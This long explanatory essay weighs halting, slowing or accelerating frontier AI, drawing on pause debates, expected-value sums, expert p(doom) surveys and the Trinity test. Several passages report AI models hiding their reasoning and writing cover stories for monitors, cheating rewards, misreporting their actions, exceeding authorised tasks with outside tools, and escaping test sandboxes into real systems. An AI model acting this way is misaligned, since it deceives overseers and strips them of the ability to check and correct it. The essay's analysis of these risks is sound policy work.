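# Deciding whether to halt, slow or accelerate AI when the choice is irreversible, one actor can make it alone, and the odds are disputed

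## The decision and why it is hard

A few companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI in the United States, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They train and test each model, the program at the core of a system, then decide whether to sell access to it, keep it for their own staff or set it aside. As of December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far stronger than any they have released. Many of their employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely, and some insiders say training of new ones should stop.

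This account comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen unnamed sources. The sources described the newest models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. No model is yet superintelligent, which roughly means far surpassing people in virtually every field, but the unreleased models are already remarkable in some fields. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them, a research version of the company's model Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

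The decision is hard partly because of how developers train and monitor these systems. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error and earns a reward when it passes a test, but more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating. To monitor a model, developers have relied on reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a cover story instead. Insiders disagree about whether researchers can fix this, and their anonymous accounts do not show how many employees hold each view. Both companies, however, have accepted on the record that safety may slow them down.

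A company may keep a model unreleased for reasons other than fear of it. In August Anthropic described an internal system, "Model 2", that was noticeably better at many internal tasks but that it had no plans to release. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to sell, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Its staff still used Model 2 heavily, including to write code and generate data.

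### Who can launch, withhold, stop or force a stop

A laboratory launches a system when it lets others use it, and in the simplest case its executives can do so on their own authority. President Donald Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models, as quoted by the Center for American Progress, a Washington policy institute. The executives decide how much danger everyone else will face in return for benefits that most of those people have not asked for but may well want. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom models launch as a single event because this makes the structure of the choice easier to see, though he concedes that there may instead be a series of advances and deployments that spread through the economy. This simplification also leaves out the work a system can do in the world before any customer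 uses it, as Anthropic's use of Model 2 shows.

A company that withholds a model from the public for now can still use it internally, so some of the danger remains. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests showed that the model had got worse on two measures: it did not always accurately report what it had done, and it sometimes carried on with a task beyond what the user had authorised, using outside tools as it did so. OpenAI confirmed the decision, according to *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

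A halt can also come earlier, during training and testing. Fortune (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that some of their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails. In August, OpenAI also paused the training of its most advanced models and moved resources into safety work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links that pause to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, a sealed testing environment.

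Anthropic's own delay had no such trigger. The company put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. It wanted time to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A laboratory that stops alone is therefore deciding about its place in the race as well as about safety.

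Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI proposes to stop building AI for good. Amodei called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, write in *People must remain in control of the future* that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, and they want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Jacob Coxon, a critic of both companies whose social media posts Fortune quotes, sees their conduct as a race straight to self-improving superintelligence.

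Forcing a company to stop requires some authority over it, and in June 2026 the US government found that authority in export law. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those living in the United States. Hoefer (2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality. This was an unprecedented use of export controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), and it raised the legal question of whether the government can dictate who uses an AI system. About two weeks later the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, as Tech Policy Press reported. Officials who force a stop decide on behalf of the company and its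 customers, and in this case the order affected many more people than the foreign nationals it named.

By September the White House had chosen a lighter measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page pact, which calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets it as formal approval for the industry to regulate itself, with a vague reference to future laws. If that reading is right, the companies still decide day to day whether to launch a system or hold it back.

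### Irreversible, unilateral and deeply uncertain

An irreversible choice is one whose main effects nobody can later undo without an unacceptable sacrifice. The definition is limited to main effects because almost every decision leaves some trace, and it mentions sacrifice because people can reverse many decisions if they are willing to give up enough. The June restrictions were reversible. Lutnick began to lift them within weeks, and whatever harm the interruption had done to Anthropic's customers, the models still existed for them to go back to. A catastrophe, meaning an outcome as bad as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control, could not be undone, because extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake and a permanent loss of control would leave people without the means to correct it.

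A choice is unilateral when one actor can carry it out without the agreement of the others it affects. The actor can be a person, a board or a ministry, and need not be acting secretly or in bad faith. Anthropic acted unilaterally when it postponed its training run, as did the Commerce Department when it restricted the company's models. If the choice concerns a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, it affects everyone, including all the people who have no veto over it.

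Under deep uncertainty, informed people cannot agree on the probabilities of the possible outcomes, or even on the model that would produce those probabilities (a model here is a theory of how the outcome comes about, not an AI system). The throw of a fair die is uncertain in the everyday sense, because nobody knows how it will land, but it involves only ordinary risk. Everybody agrees that each of the six faces has a one in six chance, and a doubter can check this by throwing the die hundreds of times. The odds for a new technology cannot be checked through repeated trials like this.

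The odds of disaster from advanced AI seem to be clearly in dispute. Bostrom says that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, regard doom from superintelligence as almost certain, while Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small. Inside knowledge does not settle the matter, since Mills found people close to the same two companies on opposite sides. More testing might or might not narrow the gap. If a model can recognise that it is being observed and write a cover story for its monitors, two competent researchers may draw opposite conclusions from the same clean test result.

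Amodei rejects the image of the die for a different reason. People used to imagine that building AI was, in Amodei's words, like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed probability of disaster. Amodei thinks the probability depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. This complicates the decision, because a laboratory that spends another year on safety may change the probability it was trying to estimate.

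### A sum to start from

The usual tool for choosing under ordinary risk is expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a bet on a fair die pays 30 on a six and costs 3 on any other number. Its expected value is (1/6 × 30) − (5/6 × 3) = 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. Over many throws, the bettor would gain about 2.5 per throw.

Now suppose that a laboratory has a powerful system ready. It can launch now. It can test first, which means holding the system back for a time, studying it and then choosing. Or it can decide never to launch. These options stand for accelerating, slowing and halting AI. A safe launch is worth 100 units to the world, a catastrophe costs 1,000, and never launching counts as 0. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, the expected value of launching now is

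(0.95 × 100) − (0.05 × 1,000) = 95 − 50 = 45.

On these figures, launching now beats never launching by 45 units. Testing first has no figure yet, because its value depends on how much is lost by waiting and what the laboratory learns from the test. The units are illustrative, and the 5% is an assumption, not an estimate of the real danger. Each later step in the reasoning changes one part of this calculation.

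The figure of 45 is an average, and a laboratory cannot launch the same system a thousand times. The world either gains 100 units or loses 1,000. The average is a good guide for a bettor throwing a die, who can throw again after a loss, but an irreversible catastrophe allows no further attempts.

The zero is a point to measure from and does not mean that a world without the system is free of danger. Bostrom makes this point against writers who compare developing superintelligence to Russian roulette, since a person who declines to play roulette walks away unharmed. He prefers to compare it to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The surgery may kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will do so more slowly. Likewise, without superintelligence, some 170,000 people go on dying every day.

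Bostrom's version of the sum uses years of life instead of units. Suppose that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it goes well, would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that an immediate launch kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The threshold is so high because the calculation counts only people who already exist, who would each lose 40 years on average in a catastrophe and gain 1,360 from a success. In the laboratory's sum, the loss from a catastrophe is ten times the gain from a success. Counting future generations, which Bostrom leaves for later work, would make the loss from extinction far larger. A dispute over what to count can therefore matter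 as much as one over the probabilities.

A laboratory that starts from 45 has to ask how much of each option it could reverse, how likely catastrophe is, and how wide the range of reasonable estimates is. It also has to ask what people lose while it waits and what it might learn in that time. If the probabilities remain in dispute, it needs a rule for choosing and has to settle who must prove what before anyone acts. Other laboratories may hold similar systems, so it must allow for the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a harmful step to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning actors can take it alone. Finally, it has to predict what its rivals would do if it stopped, and consider who may decide at all.

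## Sorting the options by what can be undone

A laboratory can sort its options by asking four questions about each: what it would change permanently, how long the rest would take to reverse, who could reverse it, and how anyone would know when to do so. The last two questions matter because an option that looks easy to reverse may never be reversed. A company can switch off a model within an hour, but only if somebody there sees a reason to. Repealing a ban requires enough members of parliament to want the repeal.

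The ability to reverse a decision can be lost partway through a project, as happened with NASA's Viking 1 lander. Nobody could reach the lander once it was on Mars, so the engineers built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), uses the case to show that a mistake can destroy the means of correcting mistakes. A developer who plans to switch off any system that turns dangerous has to ask whether the switch would still work after the worst failures.

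Noticing is even harder if the system has reasons to hide its aims or abilities. Amodei has said that if a company had a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", everyone in Washington would know it. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, replies that a misaligned superintelligence would probably understand its own situation well enough to conceal them. In that case, the developer could have a working switch and see no reason to use it.

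### Five options on the checklist

The options below are versions of the three in the running example. Publishing a model's weights and serving it to customers are ways to launch now. Internal use and a finite pause leave time to test first. A treaty ban with no end date comes closest to never launching.

| Option | What it changes for good | Time to reverse the rest | Who could reverse it | How anyone would notice |
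|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | Strangers hold copies they can run and alter | No full reversal | Nobody, once copies spread | Reports of misuse, often late |
| Serve the model from company servers | Harm already done; answers users have already acted on | Hours to cut off access, longer for customers who depend on it | The company, or a government with authority over it | Usage records, complaints, outside tests |
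| Use it only inside the laboratory | Code, data and research that staff have built on | Hours to stop using it, months to replace its work | The company's managers | Staff and their monitoring tools |
| Pause training for a fixed time | Deaths and lost benefits during the pause; perhaps a lead over rivals | None: it ends on its date | Whoever imposed it | Safety results, rivals' progress |
| Ban AI by treaty with no end date | The same losses, growing each year | Years of negotiation | The member states together | Poorly, since nobody sees benefits that never arrived |

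The Commerce Department's June order showed the practical difference between the first two rows. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because its customers used the models without holding the weights. If the company had published the weights, it could not have complied.

A developer can quickly stop using a model internally, but only a few people are in a position to see that it should, and most of them have a stake in the model's success. Anthropic could stop using Model 2 tomorrow, but it could not easily remove the model's output from everything that later depends on it. If a model escaped by copying its own weights to outside computers, matters would be much worse, because its developer would be in much the same position as one that had published them.

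A fixed pause and an open-ended ban differ in purpose as well as length. *Deconfusing pauses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments can slow AI with familiar regulatory and economic measures to buy time for safety work, but that a long-term moratorium would take unprecedented international cooperation. Even a ban with no end date need not be permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, yet Bostrom observes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

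### Permanent losses on both sides

Launching a powerful system risks extinction or a lasting loss of human control. It could also leave a few people with power that nobody else can take back. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns of an "extreme and hard-to-reverse concentration of power" and proposes, among other measures, spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries. Some safeguards, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before AI progress speeds up sharply.

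Waiting also causes permanent losses. Ending a pause does not bring back the people who died during it, and a ban that is never lifted would deprive all later generations of whatever good the technology could have done. A laboratory therefore cannot decide simply by choosing the reversible option, because no option is fully reversible.

Still, a lasting ban differs from extinction because it leaves people alive who could change their minds. Calling the ban permanent is therefore a prediction about what they will choose. Extinction also prevents future generations from existing, a loss that Bostrom sets aside. Häggström objects to that omission.

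### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or just a campaign for one, could do harm beyond the delay itself. He calls many of them quite plausible but does not estimate how likely any of them is.

The first danger is that a government presents a moratorium as brief, then turns it into a ban in practice or keeps extending it without ever declaring it permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who balks at cold water. People dread an immediate shock so much more than a distant one that they say "not today" each time the launch date arrives. Even people with consistent preferences can keep delaying. If those in charge are always young and healthy enough to gain from waiting a few decades, their successors will have their own reasons to wait when that time is up. The controls that enforce the pause may also push society in a totalitarian direction.

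A pause may shift AI work to less careful actors. Researchers may go underground or move to less cooperative states, and treaty signatories may cheat secretly or come into conflict over accusations of cheating. If the pause exempts national security, the work moves from civilian laboratories to military ones, where Bostrom expects more emphasis on destructive uses, less openness and perhaps less competent work on alignment. Even a failed campaign for a pause could contribute to this militarisation by persuading governments that AI is strategically valuable.

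Chips and algorithms also keep improving during a pause, even though nobody is training the largest models. When the pause ends, developers can use all of those gains at once. The resulting jump may be more dangerous than steady progress, and people will have had no chance to get used to weaker systems first. In the extreme case, the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, where no government could control it.

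If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that they need. If nobody heeds the warnings and no catastrophe follows, the people who gave them lose credibility. A campaign might also radicalise some of its supporters, or prompt AI companies to unite defensively and marginalise safety researchers. Bostrom also worries about box-ticking rules that add cost without reducing danger, a recession that makes people more inclined to fight over resources, and longer exposure to dangers that better AI could have reduced.

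These failures differ widely on the checklist. Legislators can repeal a bad rule, and economies recover from recessions. But nobody can take back a sudden jump in capability, and a surveillance state may remain after the reason for building it is gone.

The case against an indefinite pause relies heavily on the risk that it becomes permanent. Some pauses do end. Biologists suspended some research on recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed it within a few years. But after the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month shutdown of its oldest nuclear reactors, then went on to phase out nuclear power altogether. Opponents of an indefinite pause expect AI to follow the German pattern, because nobody knows how to prove that a system is safe when the fear is that it conceals its intentions. If a pause ends only when developers supply that proof, it may never end. Computing power would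 also build up in the meantime, so the longer the pause lasted, the bigger the jump in AI capabilities people would fear on lifting it.

A ban would also become harder to enforce over time. If the price of computing halves every two to three years, a ban that made hardware ten times more expensive would lose its effect in roughly seven to ten years. Authorities would then have to monitor ever smaller computers and ever more researchers. The opponents conclude that a ban lasting many decades would probably require something like a worldwide police state.

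There is some tension in this argument, because a ban is unlikely to last for ever if the incentives to break it are so strong. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a reply to the fear of a permanent pause, describes one as incredibly hard to start and maintain, and puts the probability at between 1% and 10%. Bostrom himself thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, and worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with broad discretion over timing. Hardening is therefore mostly a danger of a tightly enforced global ban, while displacement is mostly a danger of a loose one, which leaves many places for the work to move to.

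Bostrom worries least about a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, though current leads are short. A government moratorium can last longer but involves bureaucracy and the military. Bostrom thinks it is more likely to last too long if it comes from a political movement against AI than from officials' technical judgement. A verified international ban might avoid exempting the military, but it carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent. He sees more promise in a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

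Supporters of a pause can also reply that if it lapses too soon, people can start another, whereas nobody could try again after an extinction. The nuclear powers' 1958 moratorium on weapons tests broke down in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, but two years later the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. A second pause would not bring back anyone who died in the meantime, and it would need a public still willing to listen after the first. But most of the failures on Bostrom's list leave somebody able to try again.

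### Whether there is only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a failed launch of the first superintelligence allows no second try. Yudkowsky's claim is about the project as a whole, and he does not deny that developers can learn from many small mistakes along the way. Similarly, a shoe company can redesign a shoe many times but usually gets only one chance to survive as a business. France also applied the lessons of an earlier war, the First World War, when it began building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts, in 1929. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest faster than French planners had thought possible, and France had no chance to extend the forts.

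Yudkowsky doubts that developers can learn enough from weaker systems, because every experiment they are sure to survive takes place under different conditions from running a system that could overpower humanity. A weak system that reasons correctly will conclude that it cannot do so, and its good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger system would behave, just as repaying a ten-dollar loan is poor evidence that someone would be honest with a billion.

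NASA faced a milder version of the problem with Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that lost contact three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months in space, and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth could not fully reproduce those conditions. NASA's engineers knew the relevant physics and had experience from earlier probes, whereas AI developers understand far less about what happens inside their models.

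Yudkowsky thinks gradual progress does not remove the difficulty, just as France had no time to rebuild its defences even though German battalions crossed the border one after another. He thinks a plan to have several superintelligences keep one another in check does not remove it either, because a failure of that plan could be just as final.

Commenters on the essay question how much this proves. They accept that there will be a first critical try, but say that how much developers can learn beforehand is a matter of degree. Some kinds of misalignment may appear early, in systems weak enough to study. Others may appear only after developers have used earlier AI systems to do a great deal of safety work. How much the argument proves then depends on how well lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones, which cannot be estimated from Yudkowsky's historical cases.

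In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will come gradually, as the economy adopts it, rather than through one decisive launch. In slides with the same title, Narayanan expects the transformation to unfold "over decades" and says of catastrophic risks that "we have work to do but we're on track". On that timetable, people would find and correct failures while they were still small. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore make resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, their main approach to catastrophic risk. They warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

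*AI is not normal technology* credits Narayanan and Kapoor with good points about slow adoption in safety-critical fields, but argues that they understate AI's impact. They describe what they see as the median outcome and do not attach probabilities to it. They could be right about that outcome and still leave open what happens in the worst one in twenty cases, which matter to this decision because the running example puts its loss of 1,000 units there. Slow adoption by customers also does not protect against what a model does inside the laboratory.

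According to a Lawfare review, Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves open what happens before the first superhuman system, and the events of 2026 do not settle the question either. The companies noticed and responded to that summer's escapes from testing environments, which is the kind of correction Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But if models write cover stories for their monitors, as Mills's sources describe, lessons from early systems may not apply well to later ones. The sensible course for a laboratory is to treat a step as its only try if failure could disable its means of correcting mistakes, and to treat other steps as repeatable.

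### Turning one step into several

A developer can sometimes divide a launch into smaller steps and keep the least reversible one for last. In *Real Option AI*, I. Sebastian Buhai (2025) uses a mathematical model to explain why companies release AI in steps. In economics, a real option is the right to make an investment later instead of now. The firm in the model has two such options. A "patch", such as a minor fine-tune, is cheap and easy to reverse, while a "pivot", such as a new base model, costs more and is harder to reverse.

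The firm privately observes the state of its technology and reputation, *z*, which drifts partly at random. Because each move has a fixed cost, the firm does nothing while *z* stays between two triggers. If *z* falls to the lower trigger, the firm patches, and if *z* rises to the upper trigger, it pivots. Each move resets *z* to a target level. Write *V* for the firm's value at a given state and *K*₁ for the cost of a patch. At the lower trigger, waiting and patching are worth exactly the same:

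*V*(lower trigger) = *V*(patch target) − *K*₁.

If a patch costs 2 units, the firm waits until the improved state is worth 2 units more than the present one. The same condition holds at the upper trigger, with the pivot's target and its larger cost, *K*₂. The resulting two-stage release sequence matches what Buhai sees at the major laboratories: a long wait, some patches, another wait, then a pivot.

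The firm also controls how often it publishes performance and safety results, and customers adopt the product once public confidence passes a cutoff. Just before a major move, the firm announces a short quiet window in which it publishes nothing. Buhai predicts that published results will thin out before big releases, and that debt will distort the timing of pivots but not of easily reversed patches, and leaves both predictions for others to test. In the model, the firm pursues its own interest, so harm to outsiders counts only as far as it affects the firm. Commercial motives alone can thus produce a staged release, but they may leave outsiders with the least current information just before the step that is hardest to reverse.

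In April 2026 Anthropic began releasing a new class of model in stages for safety reasons. Citing a leap in hacking ability, it restricted the first model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software in a programme called Project Glasswing. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026).

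The April step was easy to reverse, since Anthropic could withdraw access from a short list of partners. Its most lasting effect was good, because software flaws stay fixed after the model that helped find them is gone. It is less certain how much danger the restriction averted. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. A restricted release also works best against misuse by people. It would do much less against a model that behaved well with a few partners and turned on its users once it was widely released, which is closer to the failure Yudkowsky fears.

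The running example can put a figure on that difference. Suppose the laboratory launches in stages, and the slower start lowers the value of a safe launch from 100 units to 95. The chance of a dangerous failure is still 5%. Let *s* be the share of those failures that show themselves at an early stage, when the laboratory can withdraw the system and lose 20 units instead of 1,000. The expected value is then

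(0.95 × 95) − 0.05 × [20*s* + 1,000(1 − *s*)] = 40.25 + 49*s*.

If every dangerous failure stays hidden until full release, *s* is 0 and the staged launch is worth 40.25 units, less than the 45 from launching all at once. If 60% of failures appear early, the staged launch is worth 69.65. The two options are worth the same when *s* is just under 10%. A laboratory can therefore prefer stages without rejecting Yudkowsky's argument outright, as long as it believes that about one dangerous failure in ten would give warning in time. Each failure that gives no warning still means a loss of 1,000 units, and even in the 60% case the chance of such a catastrophe is 2%.

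## Putting a range on the chance of catastrophe

The 5% chance of catastrophe in the running example is an assumption, and a laboratory making a real decision would want a better estimate. Past launches can't provide one, because nobody has launched a superintelligence, and if the first launch killed everyone, no one would be left to record the result. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. Insiders instead share their best guesses, which they call "p(doom)".

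A laboratory still has to act on some view of the odds, since holding a system back is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares its position with that of the engineers who warned NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986. Those engineers also had no large statistical trials to draw on. Risk managers often have to use imprecise, contested probabilities based on experts' judgement because they have nothing else.

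### What an estimate can rest on

Test results and incidents come closest to a count. An analyst could divide the number of escapes from testing environments that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the summer of 2026 by the number of test runs to get a rate of small failures for one generation of models under one set of conditions. To turn that rate into a chance of extinction, the analyst would need a theory of how small failures lead to fatal ones, and informed people disagree about that theory.

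A second method splits the catastrophe into stages and multiplies their probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe requires that someone builds a superhuman system, its aims conflict with people's, nobody notices in time, and it can overpower everyone who resists. If each stage has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of catastrophe is about 6%. At 80% each it is 41%, and at 30% each it is less than 1%. Fairly ordinary disagreements about the stages can therefore change the answer about fiftyfold. The list may also omit other routes to disaster.

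*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets out several scenarios of this kind. One, which matches the views of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, gives a risk below 0.01%. The stage values are rough guesses chosen to fit what experts already say, so the scenarios show what someone must believe to hold a given p(doom), but they don't test whether that belief is right.

The remaining method is to ask people. A survey collects their answers once, while a forecasting tournament usually lets them exchange reasons and revise. Organisers can score forecasters on questions that resolve soon. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast was about right for most of the tests related to AI research. Three-quarters of the same forecasters put the chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, above 10%. Their success in predicting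 test scores a year ahead is weak evidence that they are right about this, because nobody has been able to score forecasts of extinction.

### Surveys and tournaments

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, supplies some of the newest forecasts. Its size varies between rounds, but one in 2025 had 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people from industry and staff of policy institutes, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the organisers asked how likely AI was to cause, by 2100, a catastrophe that killed over a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

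These forecasts depend on how fast AI progresses, and the panel may have expected slower progress than has occurred. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician has already used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. One early success is a reason to take the rapid scenario seriously, though it does not refute a 60% forecast. The median of 10% also does not show how much the experts agree. Across all the panel's questions, differences between experts account for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

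LEAP's question also differs from the running example by including a disaster that most of humanity survives and leaving out a permanent loss of control in which few people die.

The best-known survey question comes from AI Impacts, a research group, which in 2023 asked AI researchers how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some gave very large figures. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a 2024 edition, whose results were not yet out in October 2025.

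Before an event at Harvard University, attendees answered an adapted version of that question. Their median answer fell in the 40–60% band, ten times the researchers' median, and their mean was 50.5%. The attendees had chosen to come, and the organisers had added a condition about "unimpeded" development to the question. They also answered more than two years after the researchers, when AI was considerably more capable. It is hard to tell how much each difference contributed to the higher median.

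In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the researchers' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among human experts. Developers train these models on much of the same text, so the models' answers are not independent, and their agreement is only weak evidence that the estimate is right.

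Prominent individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 10–25% from Amodei, 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 20% from his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and more than 95% from Yudkowsky. Many of these people don't specify a time period, and they use "doom" for different outcomes, so the differences between their numbers may not reflect how much they disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that LeCun puts the risk at effectively zero. Many AI experts in that paper's survey knew little about the central ideas in AI safety, which may explain some of the low estimates. But people who fear AI are more likely to enter AI safety in the first place, which may partly explain the high estimates.

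### When the two sides tried to agree

If the disagreement came mostly from unfamiliarity, long discussion should reduce it. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found a large gap between specialists in various global risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

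In April and May 2023 the institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, half of them concerned and half sceptical. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The participants worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most, but neither group moved substantially towards the other. One of the best questions was whether evaluators would conclude that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups' estimates.

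The two groups' estimates were much closer over a longer timescale. Asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as extinction or a major fall in population, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about speed. If so, the rapid progress since 2023 should have changed the sceptics' estimates more than the concerned group's, though only a repeat of the exercise could show whether it has.

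### The Trinity test

Physicists faced a similar question before the first test of an atomic bomb, code-named Trinity, in July 1945. Edward Teller asked at a 1942 meeting in Berkeley whether the bomb's heat could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. The energy released might heat the surrounding air until it fused too, spreading the reaction around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to travel to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project. Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, did his own calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview that appears in Horgan (2015), *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

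Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a classified report in 1946, the year after the test. The fire can spread only if fusion adds energy to the hot air faster than the air loses it. The air loses energy mainly through X-rays, which electrons give off as they move through the hot gas and which escape because air is transparent to them. The energy gained depends on how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, which nobody had measured. The three physicists therefore made the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that nuclei fused about as often as their size would allow and that each fusion released as much energy as it could.

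Even so, the losses were greater than the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which the physicists called the safety factor, fell to about 1.6 at extreme temperatures, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air that far. If a much larger bomb did, the escaping X-rays would draw still more energy from the electrons. The report nonetheless recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

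According to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, that basis came later, in the early 1950s, when physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a purpose-built accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The nuclei fused less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. The margin of safety had therefore been larger than the report showed, but nobody had measured it when the first bomb went off.

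According to a well-known story, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated figure came out slightly lower. The story goes back to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes.

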